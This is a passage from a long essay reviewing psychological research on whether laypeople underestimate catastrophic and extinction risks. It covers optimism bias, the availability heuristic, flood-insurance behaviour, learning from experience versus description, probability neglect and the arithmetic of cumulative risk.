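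Correcting the labels does not completely solve the problem. Suppose a man always puts his own odds (the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) at half the average. If he thinks the average risk is 40 percent and learns that it is 30, he should lower his estimate of his own risk from 25 percent to about 18. If he thinks the average is 20 percent and learns that it is 30, he should raise his estimate from 11 percent to about 18. His estimate changes slightly more after the good news than after the bad, even though he was wrong about the average by 10 points each time. Shah and colleagues concluded that no fully satisfactory test of optimistic updating existed. They applied several imperfect tests to five of their own experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating.

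Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that mislabelled cases are too few to matter. In two earlier studies, researchers had asked people to estimate the average risk as well as their own, and used the estimates of average risk to classify news as good or bad. The asymmetry remained. Garrett and Sharot also compared people's estimates of their own odds with their estimates of the average odds. In a group of 32 people, the ratio averaged 1.12, close to the value of 1 at which Bayes' rule predicts no asymmetry. This average can mislead, since a few high ratios can hide many low ones. Ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.4 also average about 1.1. But Garrett and Sharot also compared these people's revisions with the ones Bayes' rule prescribes, and found that the revisions were further from the rule after bad news than after good.

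Shah and colleagues had reported pessimistic updating for good events, which would be hard to explain if people were optimists. Garrett and Sharot also objected to the choice of those events, which included attending a friend's birthday party, because the experimenters had made up the statistics for them. Most of the percentages were low too, which left more room to revise an estimate downwards than upwards. When Garrett and Sharot simulated people who revised at random, this imbalance alone produced the reported pattern in all 1,000 runs. They then ran a new study about everyday events in the coming month, with percentages spread evenly around 50, and found optimistic updating for both good and bad events.

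Neutral events allow a cleaner test, because nobody has a motive to believe they are likely or unlikely. Burton, Harris and colleagues (*Optimism where there is none*, 2022) ran three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total and found apparently biased updating for neutral events too. The results also varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways the researchers could not interpret.

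Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reanalysed the data and added a fourth experiment that Burton and colleagues had run but left out of their combined results. Across all 500 people, three of the four measures they examined no longer showed a statistically significant bias, though p-values of 0.06 and 0.07 were close to the usual 0.05 threshold. Garrett and Sharot also tried to replicate the finding with 100 new participants and events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. The main analysis showed no asymmetry. Of the four other measures, one showed none, two showed larger revisions upwards, and one showed larger revisions downwards, as Burton and colleagues had found.

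This replication counts against a general bias for neutral events, but the disagreement between its measures supports the complaint that the results depend on the method. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* suggested that the critics run an experiment with believers in the bias, which would be more informative than further exchanges of this kind. People may also respond too little to both good and bad news. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* found widespread "conservatism", meaning that people changed their minds less than Bayes' rule required. A conservative outsider would keep a low estimate of some danger too low after seeing strong evidence, and a high estimate too high after reassurance.

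Even if Sharot and her colleagues are right about personal risks, their research gives little reason to extend the bias to risks in general. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014), Garrett and Sharot asked 32 people to estimate their own risk and the population's risk, before and after showing them the true population figure. The optimistic bias in how people updated estimates of their own risk remained in every check. People also updated their estimates of the population's risk by different amounts depending on whether the true figure was lower or higher than they had thought, but this difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences in people's starting points.

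Those starting points were too pessimistic. People overestimated the population risk for about 45 of the 80 events and underestimated it for about 31. Garrett and Sharot's reported averages imply that people put their own risk at roughly 31 percent and the population's at roughly 36 percent, when the true figure was about 31 percent. They thought themselves safer than others mostly because they overestimated the risk to others. All of these events had probabilities between 10 and 70 percent, and guesses tend towards the middle of the scale, so this does not show that people would also overestimate a very rare catastrophe. But it does make it harder to cite optimism bias as a reason to think they would underestimate one.

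### When nobody can be luckier than anyone else

A person's chance of dying in a catastrophe depends on two things:

P(I die in it) = P(it happens) × P(I die, if it happens).

Comparative optimism can affect people's estimates of their own chance of dying if a catastrophe happens, but not their estimates of how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that would kill half of his compatriots. Because he lives in the countryside, he thinks he would have only a 20 percent chance of dying in it. He therefore puts his own risk at 2 percent and the average person's at 5 percent. If he overestimates the safety of the countryside, he may care too little about preventing the war, but his estimate of how likely the war is could still be accurate. In an extinction, everyone's chance of dying is practically 1, so there is no safer group that people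 could wrongly believe they belong to.

People could still underestimate the chance of a shared disaster because they do not want it to happen. Harris and colleagues tested a similar idea on 389 Americans. Participants looked at a map of underground watercourses and estimated the chance that a container dropped from the air would land on one. Some read that the container held poison that would kill thousands of people in their own city, and others that it would only make the water taste slightly different. In another task, they estimated the chance of rolling at least two sixes in four throws of a die, with either $100 or nothing at stake. Across the two tasks combined, people gave higher probabilities when the outcome was bad. Their estimates did not differ significantly between poison that threatened "your city" and poison that threatened a city in Europe.

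Vosgerau and other researchers had already found that people judge bad outcomes to be more likely than neutral ones. If this severity effect extends to real catastrophes, the horror of extinction might raise people's estimates of its likelihood. But the effect is not entirely reliable, since it appeared in only one of the two experiments with £5 notes. A map in a questionnaire also gives people almost all the information they need to judge the risk, but no map can show the chance of an engineered pandemic.

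People can also be optimistic in absolute terms, underestimating the true risk, without wishful thinking. The true chance of two or more sixes in four throws is about 13 percent, and the participants' average estimate was 23 percent. In the first experiment with £5 notes, people drew a counter four times from a bag of six, replacing it each time, and estimated the chance of drawing the single red one at least once. The true chance is about 52 percent, but their average estimate was 46 percent when they or another player could lose £5 and 37 percent when nothing was at stake. People were therefore too pessimistic about the die and too optimistic about the counters. Wishful thinking cannot explain the underestimate, because it was larger when no one had anything to lose.

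Optimism can explain why outsiders are less worried than specialists only if it affects outsiders more. Sharot, Korn and Dolan cite research in which financial analysts expected improbably high profits and divorce lawyers underestimated the damage divorce would do. Expertise did not prevent these mistakes, although they concerned money and clients rather than mass death.

### Personal optimism and collective pessimism

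People are often much gloomier about their country or the planet than about themselves. *Chinese anticipate their country’s future to be as bright as their personal future* summarises research in which people in the United States, Canada, France, Britain and Turkey expected mostly pleasant events in their own lives but mostly unpleasant ones in their country's future. People in China were an exception and expected both futures to be equally bright. How far people's optimism about their own lives extends to their society therefore seems to vary between countries.

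During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could ask people about a disaster that was affecting everyone. *Public perceptions of health and economic impacts during COVID-19* reports surveys in the United States, Britain and Germany between 2020 and 2022. In these, 66 percent of people thought the pandemic had affected them less, economically, than it had affected their country. Only 16 percent thought their country had suffered less than the world economy, while 73 percent thought the two had suffered equally. The first comparison has the same weakness as Weinstein's method, because if only a minority lose their jobs, most people really are better off than the average. Optimism was much less common in the second comparison, which is closer to the case of extinction, where nobody is spared, because it compares large groups.

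The best-known evidence about the planet comes from a 2009 study by the psychologist Robert Gifford and colleagues. They asked 3,232 people in 18 countries to assess the current and future state of the environment in their local area, their country and the world. In 15 of the countries, people thought that current conditions were better near home than far away, a pattern called "spatial optimism". But in every country except one, people expected the environment to get worse at all three levels. *Attitude counts for the environment*, a summary from Gifford's university, the University of Victoria, contrasts this pronounced pessimism with the overconfidence that people in North American surveys usually show about themselves.

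Other writers have used the same survey as evidence of optimism. The British Academy's *Optimism bias and climate change* points out that people thought themselves safer than those living elsewhere and safer than future generations, and calls these beliefs spatial and temporal bias. A woman who says that the environment will be worse in 25 years is showing comparative optimism, because she implies that she is better off than her grandchildren will be. But she is also predicting that things will go badly, which is the opposite of absolute optimism. Her prediction matters more than the comparison to the question of whether outsiders underestimate catastrophe.

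More recent research supports the pessimistic half of Gifford's findings better than the optimistic half. *Cross-cultural evidence for temporal pessimism about climate change harm* analyses answers from 108,946 people, who consistently judged that climate change would do more harm to future generations. In *Climate change risk perceptions and the problem of scale*, Tvinnereim, Lægreid and colleagues (2020) report that the evidence that people think climate change threatens distant places more than their own is mixed, and that many of the studies failed to rule out other explanations.

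People may be gloomier about distant places because, as Our World in Data observes, they know their own neighbourhood from experience and the rest of the world more from the media. For example, they see that the local river is clean but read about oil spills elsewhere. Newspaper coverage seems to similarly distort people's estimates of how common different causes of death are.

People can expect decline without expecting a catastrophe, let alone the end of the world. They may be sure that the air will get dirtier and the summers hotter without considering the chance that most of humanity will die. Gifford's respondents said whether conditions would improve or worsen, so they could have been right about the direction while badly underestimating the worst that might happen. Still, their answers count against the idea that ordinary people assume everything will turn out well.

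Personal optimism may have more effect on what people do. Sharot, Korn and Dolan cite evidence that people who underestimate their own risks are less likely to take precautions such as practising safe sex or saving for retirement. Someone who expects hard times for the country but a pleasant life for herself may see little reason to store food or support costly safety measures, even if she thinks disaster is as likely as a specialist does.

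## Does the lack of a remembered precedent make people dismiss a danger?

Yudkowsky based his argument about unremembered disasters on psychologists' research into how people judge frequency and a geographer's research into how people living beside rivers think about floods. Both give his argument some support. But people also overestimate some rare dangers and pay too much to avoid others, so we can't tell from rarity alone which mistake to expect.

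### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, introduced the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things tend to be easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy or hard to find. In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median guess was that first place was twice as common, and paying people for accuracy did not help. Words are easier to recall by their first letter, so people thought of "kitchen" before "ask".

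People have no examples of human extinction to recall. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge events of this kind by trying to imagine a story that leads to them. An event seems likely if they can think of many plausible stories or a single especially compelling one, and almost impossible if they can't think of any. Tversky and Kahneman presented this as speculation, but a later experiment of theirs, which Yudkowsky describes, fits it well. One group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break, and they gave higher probabilities than the first group, which is the same mistake that students made about Linda the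 bank teller.

The availability heuristic therefore implies that people will dismiss unprecedented events that they also find hard to imagine, but not necessarily other unprecedented events.

### Floods and memory

The geographer Robert Kates interviewed householders and business owners on the flood plain of LaFollette, Tennessee, where a creek had flooded badly in 1950. In his 1962 study he described people on flood plains as "very much prisoners of their experience". Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they worried about. Their precautions also lapsed. William Travis, in *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates*, highlights shopkeepers who stocked up on sandbags after the flood, gradually got rid of the sand, and eventually could not say where the bags were.

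Most of the people Kates interviewed did not deny that floods would return. They saw the flood of 1950 as one of a series, though some believed that dredging the creek had ended the danger. But they failed to imagine a much larger flood. Someone could likewise expect more pandemics but assume that none will be much worse than COVID-19. Kates also found no association between how long people had been on the flood plain and whether they expected another flood, which does not fit well with the idea that people judge the danger simply by how many floods they have seen. Expert estimates were unreliable too. According to Travis, Kates found one calculation of the once-in-a-thousand-years flood that was about one and a half times as large as another source's "maximum probable flood".

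Even a perfect memory is a poor guide to rare events. If a flood has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in 30 years is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74,

and if the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, it is

0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.97.

So someone with 30 years of memory has a 74 percent chance of never having seen the first kind of flood, and a 97 percent chance of never having seen the second. Thirty years without a flood are therefore weak evidence about which rate is correct. If she first thought both rates equally likely, she should now give the lower one a probability of 57 percent.

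Suppose instead that people treat what they remember as the true rate, and that 100 towns on separate rivers each face a 1 percent yearly risk of flooding. About 74 of the towns have had no flood for 30 years, and their residents put the risk at zero. The other 26 have had at least one, and their residents put it at 1 in 30 or more, over three times the true figure. Most people are then too calm and a minority far too worried, but the estimates average about 1 percent across all the towns, so people as a whole do not underestimate the risk.

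Extinction is different because nobody is in the position of the people in the 26 towns. Everyone who can be asked about extinction belongs to a species that has survived so far, so anyone who estimates its rate from memory alone will always answer zero. The argument from memory is therefore strongest for extinction, but it still depends on people judging extinction by memory, when they could also imagine it, read about it or reason from evidence.

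### Buying insurance after a flood

In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, the economist Justin Gallagher (2013) tested whether memory affects what people do about floods. The US government sets the price of flood insurance and does not raise it for people whose homes have flooded, so a price change would not explain a rise in sales after a flood. Gallagher followed sales from 1990 to 2007 in communities across most of the country. The number of policies per person rose by 8 percent in the year of a flood and peaked the next year at 9 percent above its earlier level. It then declined, and after nine years he could no longer detect an effect. When another flood struck the same place, the pattern repeated.

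One more flood should not have taught these homeowners much, because most communities had decades of flood records and official maps showed the risk to each property. Gallagher simulated people who learned from 50 years of floods in their county without giving recent years extra weight. Insurance sales jumped after a flood and then faded, but the simulated people's beliefs did not. Real homeowners therefore seemed to give recent floods more weight than old ones. In a summary of the research, Gallagher (2014) contrasts them with people who learned of a cluster of cancer cases that all occurred within three years. Those people's reactions were consistent with using all the information they had, perhaps because none of it was old.

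Some of the apparent forgetting may come from people moving house. Insurance sales fell back quickly in communities with growing populations but stayed high in shrinking ones, as expected if newcomers had never heard about the last flood. But sales did not jump more in counties with many new arrivals, so Gallagher considered the evidence for this explanation mixed.

He also looked at communities that had not flooded but shared a local television market with places that had. Sales there rose by about a third as much as in the flooded communities, and the increase lasted six years. Neither the distance from the flood nor the similarity of the two places' flood histories made a difference. Seeing a flood on the news apparently had some effect on people who had no new flood of their own to remember, even when it told them little about their own risk.

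Insurance sales are an imperfect measure of what people believe. For most homeowners, the premium was 30 to 40 percent higher than the damage the government expected, so someone who could afford the loss might understand the risk and still decline. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2024) cites estimates that more than two thirds of flood-exposed properties in the United States have no flood insurance. Many of their owners may underestimate the risk, but others may be short of money or expect government help. The increase after a flood was also modest. A town with 200 policies would have gained about 18, so most uninsured people still did not buy insurance.

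### Learning from experience and from description

People who learn about a risk by living with it can respond very differently from people who read about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) demonstrated this in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read a description of each pair of gambles. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press them as often as they liked to see the outcomes before choosing one to play for real money.

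In one problem, the students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble had a slightly larger expected loss, 3.2 points. Of the students who read the description, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who pressed the buttons. The second group acted as if the rare loss mattered less. They treated rare gains the same way. When the choice was between a certain gain of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of winning 32, only 20 percent of those who pressed the buttons took the gamble, compared with 48 percent of those who read the description.

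Most of the students who sampled stopped too early to learn the odds. In each problem, the typical student pressed the two buttons a total of 15 times. In the problem with the chance of winning 32 points, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32. Students chose an option with a rare bad outcome 92 percent of the time when they had seen that outcome less often than its true probability implied, and 50 percent of the time when they had seen it at least as often as expected.

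Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. On average, choices from description and from experience differed by 9.7 percentage points. The difference was about 20 points when one of the options was safe and much smaller when both were risky. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36 percent of trials. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, though some of it remained when people's samples matched the true odds.

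A student who has never seen the 32 lacks information that a description would supply, but she hasn't reasoned incorrectly about the draws she saw. If outsiders neglect catastrophes for the same reason, telling them the odds should help, provided somebody knows the odds.

Experience can also mislead experts. Hertwig and Wulff, in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, compare how a doctor and a parent think about the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. If the vaccine causes a seizure in 2 out of 10,000 children, a doctor would have to give about 23,000 injections to have a 99 percent chance of seeing one. A new parent can read about seizures in minutes. The parent may therefore give the risk too much weight, and the doctor too little. With global catastrophes the roles are roughly reversed, because specialists regularly read descriptions of disaster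 while outsiders live through year after year without one. This difference in how they learn could lead them to disagree, but it would not show who was right.

Most people have both descriptions of nuclear war and experience of living without one, and experience can override a description. When people choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the certain loss at first but start to favour the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that something similar may explain why South Koreans live calmly beside a hostile nuclear power. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests and six nuclear tests between 1984 and March 2020 but did not attack South Korea with a nuclear weapon. Yet South Koreans responded quickly to COVID-19, perhaps because they had narrowly avoided an epidemic of another coronavirus, MERS,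 in 2015. This explanation is plausible, but their calm about missiles could also mean that they see the danger and can do little about it.

### When rare dangers get too much weight

The best-known evidence that people overestimate rare dangers is a 1978 study of causes of death by psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues. *Availability*, in Read the Sequences, recounts that people thought homicide killed more people than suicide, when suicide killed twice as many. They also thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. People may guess towards the middle of the range when they are unsure, which would make their guesses too high for rare causes and too low for common ones, but would not make them put the causes in the wrong order. Selective newspaper coverage probably accounts for much of this error.

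These causes of death were rare but familiar, and each kills someone in the country in most years. The study therefore shows that publicity can raise estimates of a rare danger, but it does not show that people overestimate dangers that have never killed anyone.

A second reason to expect overreaction comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles whose odds they know. In this theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. The version they published in 1992 calculates the weight of a probability *p* as

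*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is a number estimated from people's choices, about 0.69 for losses. With that value, a 1 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4 percent, and a 0.1 percent chance a weight of about 0.8 percent. People who follow this formula would act as if the smaller risk were eight times as large as it is.

This is a claim about choices, and Hertwig and colleagues stress that decision weights do not represent the probabilities people would give if asked. Someone may buy expensive insurance against a 1 percent risk while knowing that it is 1 percent. Likewise, students who took the gamble after pressing buttons did not necessarily believe that a rare loss was impossible. The formula is also doubtful for the tiny probabilities that many people would assign to extinction. The American Economic Association (2016) summarises the research as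 showing that people sometimes exaggerate very small probabilities and sometimes neglect them entirely.

Dread can make people give less weight to a danger's probability. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported how different groups had ranked 30 activities and technologies by riskiness. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. Laypeople's rankings depended heavily on dread, which they felt most about dangers that seemed uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. When researchers asked for the number of deaths per year instead, laypeople's answers were closer to the technical estimates, so their high ranking of nuclear power did not come simply from misjudging how many people it killed. They may have been worried about an accident that had not happened yet, which is the kind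 of worry that specialists in catastrophe say outsiders lack.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to disregard the odds when they feel strong emotion. *Probability Neglect* (2002) draws on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock, but only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. People knew the probability in every case, but it hardly affected what they would pay to avoid the shock. Law students who read a gruesome description of cancer behaved the same way.

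Probability neglect makes people overreact to small risks of something dreadful, but it can also make them underreact to changes in those risks. If the chance of a terrible pandemic rose from 1 percent to 10 percent, someone who ignored the odds would be no more alarmed than before and would see little value in a policy that brought the chance back down.

Vivid details can make people willing to pay more for protection against a smaller danger than against a larger one. Yudkowsky describes a study of business students about to fly to Bangkok. Those asked about terrorism insurance for the flight home offered $17.19 on average, while those asked about insurance for the whole trip, which includes the flight home, offered $7.44. People might similarly take a particular story about a stolen virus more seriously than "human extinction from any cause".

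### A danger known from films and news

Most people have learned about extinction from sources other than experience, such as reading about asteroids or watching films about nuclear war. Gallagher's evidence on television viewers shows that people respond to disasters they have seen only on a screen. Tversky and Kahneman remarked that many readers must have found an accidental nuclear war more likely after watching a film about one. They were appealing to common experience and did not test the claim. They compared the effect to the temporary rise in people's fear of accidents after they pass an overturned car, so any effect of a film may also be short-lived.

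A film about an asteroid differs from both halves of the button experiment. The students either read the exact odds or saw outcomes in roughly the proportions in which they occurred, whereas the film gives no odds, and the number of such films has little to do with the number of asteroids. Hertwig and Wulff make a similar point about health warnings, which often name a danger without saying how likely it is. When people learn about a danger in this way, how easily they can imagine it probably predicts their estimates better than prospect theory or the button experiments do.

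If people judge a danger by how easily they can imagine it, outsiders' errors should differ from one danger to another. Outsiders should give relatively high probabilities to asteroid strikes, nuclear war and robot uprisings, which they have seen in many films, and relatively low ones to dangers that are hard to picture. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to consider only the simplest stories, in which most things stay as they are. People would then easily overlook a war that leads to famine and then to an epidemic that governments can no longer contain. Researchers could test this by asking identically worded questions about several dangers and checking whether the ones people find easiest to imagine get the highest estimates.

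Films may do less to correct the mistake Kates found in LaFollette, where people expected another flood but not a much larger one. Most disaster films end with survivors, and many end with the disaster averted. A viewer might therefore come to think that a nuclear war is likely, but not that it could kill everyone.

Availability could mislead specialists too. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that dwelling on an outcome makes it easier to bring to mind, and so makes it seem more likely. Specialists who spend their careers thinking of ways for humanity to die out may therefore overestimate the risk. They can check their intuitions against models and historical data, which most outsiders never do, but these checks help less where the data are thin and the model rests on the specialist's own judgement.

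## Do people see how small yearly risks add up?

Someone can know the yearly risk of a disaster and still misjudge the risk over a lifetime. A home with a 1 percent chance of flooding each year has about a 1 in 4 chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, even though 1 percent sounds negligible. If most people miss this, they could underestimate the chance of a catastrophe this century even if they judge this year's chance correctly.

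### The arithmetic

Cumulative risk is the chance that an event happens at least once over many periods. The easiest way to calculate it is to find the chance that the event never happens and subtract that from 1. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of one safe year is 1 − *p* and the chance of *n* safe years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So

P(at least one event in *n* years) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The formula assumes that *p* is the same every year and that what happens in one year does not affect the odds in later years. The table compares the formula's results with those of a cruder method, multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years.

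| Yearly risk | Years | Chance of at least one event | Yearly risk × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 18% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 22% | 25% |
| 1% | 30 | 26% | 30% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 100% |

Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives the expected number of floods, so it counts a period with two floods twice. It therefore overstates the chance of at least one flood, slightly when the total is small but by a lot when the total approaches 100 percent.

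If the risk changes from year to year, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

The order of good and bad years doesn't affect the cumulative risk, which depends mostly on the sum of the yearly risks. Fifty years at 2 percent followed by fifty years at zero give a cumulative risk of 64 percent, almost the same as a century at 1 percent. But a lasting trend matters a great deal. A danger that stays at 0.2 percent a year has a 63 percent chance of striking within 500 years. If the yearly risk instead starts at 0.2 percent and halves every decade, the cumulative risk never reaches 4 percent.

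Uncertainty about *p* lowers the cumulative risk. Suppose a woman thinks a danger is equally likely to be imaginary or to carry a real risk of 2 percent a year. Her estimate for next year is then 1 percent. Putting 1 percent into the formula gives 63 percent for a century, but her estimate should be 43 percent, because there is an even chance that nothing will ever happen and an 87 percent chance of disaster otherwise. Each safe year is some evidence that the danger is imaginary, so the years are not independent from her point of view.

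### Experiments with a right answer

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on coloured marbles in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). Tversky and Kahneman describe three of the bets in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974):

- drawing a red marble once from a bag in which half are red (a 50 percent chance);
- drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90 percent are red, replacing the marble each time (48 percent);
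- drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10 percent are red (52 percent).

Most people preferred the second bet to the first and the first to the third, so they chose the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring, in which people start from the chance of a single draw, 90 or 10 percent, and adjust too little. They expected people to underestimate the chance that a complex system such as a nuclear reactor will fail for the same reason, since it can fail in many ways that are each unlikely.

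A century without a catastrophe is like drawing seven red marbles in a row, and a century with at least one catastrophe is like drawing at least one red marble in seven tries. Bar-Hillel's result therefore suggests that people will overestimate the chance of a century without a catastrophe and underestimate the chance of a century with one. It does not show by how much, because the three chances in the experiment were each only two percentage points from the next.

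Some people do not realise that risk accumulates at all. Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990), in *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises*, asked participants about the chance of avoiding pregnancy over different lengths of time with various contraceptives. According to McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2009), in *Understanding cumulative risk*, only half realised that this chance keeps falling. The others thought that it stayed the same, rose, or went up and down. Many of those who knew that it fell underestimated how fast. Participants also failed to see that a small difference between two contraceptives becomes a large one over time. McCloy and colleagues give the example of two drugs with yearly side-effect risks of 1 and 3 percent, which become 10 and 26 percent over ten years.

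Doyle's *Judging Cumulative Risk* (1997) reports more encouraging results. In one of the problems that McCloy and colleagues describe, people were told that a natural hazard had a 0.5 percent chance of hitting their house in any year, and they estimated the chance that it would hit at least once in periods of up to 50 years. Only 16 percent failed to see that the risk grows with time, compared with 28 percent for similar questions about contraception. When Doyle asked for the chance of escaping harm instead, the failure rates rose to 25 percent for the hazard and 50 percent for contraception.

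Most of Doyle's participants used some method to work out the cumulative risk, but almost none used the right one. The most common was multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years, which gave some people probabilities above 100 percent. For the house, multiplying gives 25 percent over 50 years, when the correct figure is 22 percent. Someone who ignores accumulation and answers 0.5 percent underestimates the risk by a factor of 44.

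*Is there something special with probabilities?* (Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer, 2015) studied the same problem using a production line with four steps, each of which could cause a fault. If the chances are 5, 2, 0 and 1 percent, the chance of at least one fault is 7.8 percent. Adding them gives 8 percent, while averaging them gives 2. Across three experiments, people mostly relied on additive shortcuts, which were surprisingly accurate. Adding is almost exactly right as long as the total risk is below about 20 percent. Averaging always underestimates the risk when more than one step can fail, and would produce the preferences Bar-Hillel found.

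A group's average can hide this split. Suppose 100 people answer Doyle's question about the house over 50 years. Twenty ignore accumulation and say 0.5 percent, and eighty multiply the yearly risk by 50 and say 25 percent. Their average is about 20 percent, slightly below the correct 22, so the group underestimates the risk on average even though four fifths of its members overestimate it.

In *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues found a similar split in estimates of flood risk. One cluster of people severely underestimated the risk, and another moderately overestimated it. Those who underestimated it also took more risks when choosing whether to protect themselves. *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* describes a quiz in which people guessed the chance of exposure to the virus at gatherings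 of different sizes, where the risk adds up over guests instead of years. The guesses were only 2.5 percentage points too low on average, but many were far too high or far too low.

Researchers may use the multiplication shortcut too. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, tested ways of explaining COVID-19 risk to 1,592 Americans on the day before Thanksgiving in 2020. Their graphics stated that if 4 percent of a community is infected, a dinner for ten carries a 40 percent risk, which is 4 percent multiplied by ten. If each guest independently has a 4 percent chance of being infected, the chance that at least one is infected is 34 percent.

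### The same risk over a longer period

Even people who could do the calculation may never attempt it, because a yearly or daily risk seems too small to think about. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein proposed this in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978) as a reason few American drivers wore seat belts. They estimated that 1 car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, that adds up to roughly a 1 percent chance of a fatal accident and a 33 percent chance of at least one disabling injury.

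They cited an earlier experiment of theirs in which people managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against several hazards. Each policy cost $500, and each hazard had an expected loss just below that. When the hazard was a 25 percent chance of losing $1,980, 73 percent of players bought insurance. When it was a 0.2 percent chance of losing $247,500, and with it the farm, only 33 percent did. People who weigh risks this way will neglect a rare catastrophe even if they know its probability.

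In a study of seat belts, Slovic and colleagues told 79 people, mostly students, the risks of driving either per trip or per lifetime. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39 percent expected to wear a seat belt more often. In the per-trip group, 10 percent expected any change in their habits. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 78 percent in the lifetime group and 54 percent in the per-trip group.

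The comparison has a serious flaw, because the researchers also told the lifetime group that wearing seat belts was "quite important" and the other group that it was "just not necessary". The numbers, the advice or both could have caused the difference. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and Slovic and colleagues doubted that those intentions would last through thousands of safe trips.

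A longer period does not by itself justify taking more care. Over 40,000 trips the danger is much greater than on one trip, but so is the nuisance of fastening a seat belt. If the belt is worth wearing for a lifetime, it is worth wearing on a typical trip. Someone who accepts the belt when told the lifetime risk but rejects it when told the risk per trip is being inconsistent, and only weighing the nuisance against the added safety can show which answer is wrong. Likewise, considering a century instead of a year increases both the risk of extinction and the spending to prevent it.

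Two later studies of flood risk by Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, also found that people saw more danger when given risk information for a longer period, such as 30 years, than for a single year. In a third study, photographs of houses in a flooded region also raised perceived risk, so a stronger reaction does not necessarily mean that someone has understood the arithmetic.

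Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested whether showing people the cumulative risk has a lasting effect. Earlier research gave some reason to doubt that it would, since experience can override a stated probability. In six experiments with high stakes, people could accept a certain loss or risk a larger one, much as a homeowner chooses between paying for insurance and taking a chance. People who saw the cumulative risk were more likely to choose protection, and the effect did not shrink when they chose repeatedly and saw the results. But when the risk was stated over a longer period, people responded less to the size of the probability. They may reason, correctly, that a 26 percent risk over 200 years means a much smaller yearly risk than 26 percent over 30 years.

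People may also distrust the data because the cumulative figure can seem implausibly high, as Fansher and colleagues mention. In their research, graphics that explained step by step how the risk builds up increased trust by making people feel they understood it.

### Estimates of extinction over 50, 100 and 500 years

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told people the risk for a single period. Nobody knows the yearly risk of extinction, and a person asked about the next century may not think in yearly terms. Someone who simply feels that humanity has a 5 percent chance of dying out by 2100 hasn't made a compounding error. Researchers can still ask about several periods and check whether the answers are consistent.

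In July 2018, a researcher asked 395 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, how likely humans were to go extinct within 50, 100 and 500 years. The questions came in random order, and people typed a percentage for each. About half of them saw "be wiped out" instead of "go extinct", which made no significant difference.

| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
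| Median estimate | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Constant rate that fits the 50-year median | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Constant rate that fits the 100-year median | 2.5% | 5% | 23% |
| Mean estimate | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| People who answered zero | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| People who answered 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |

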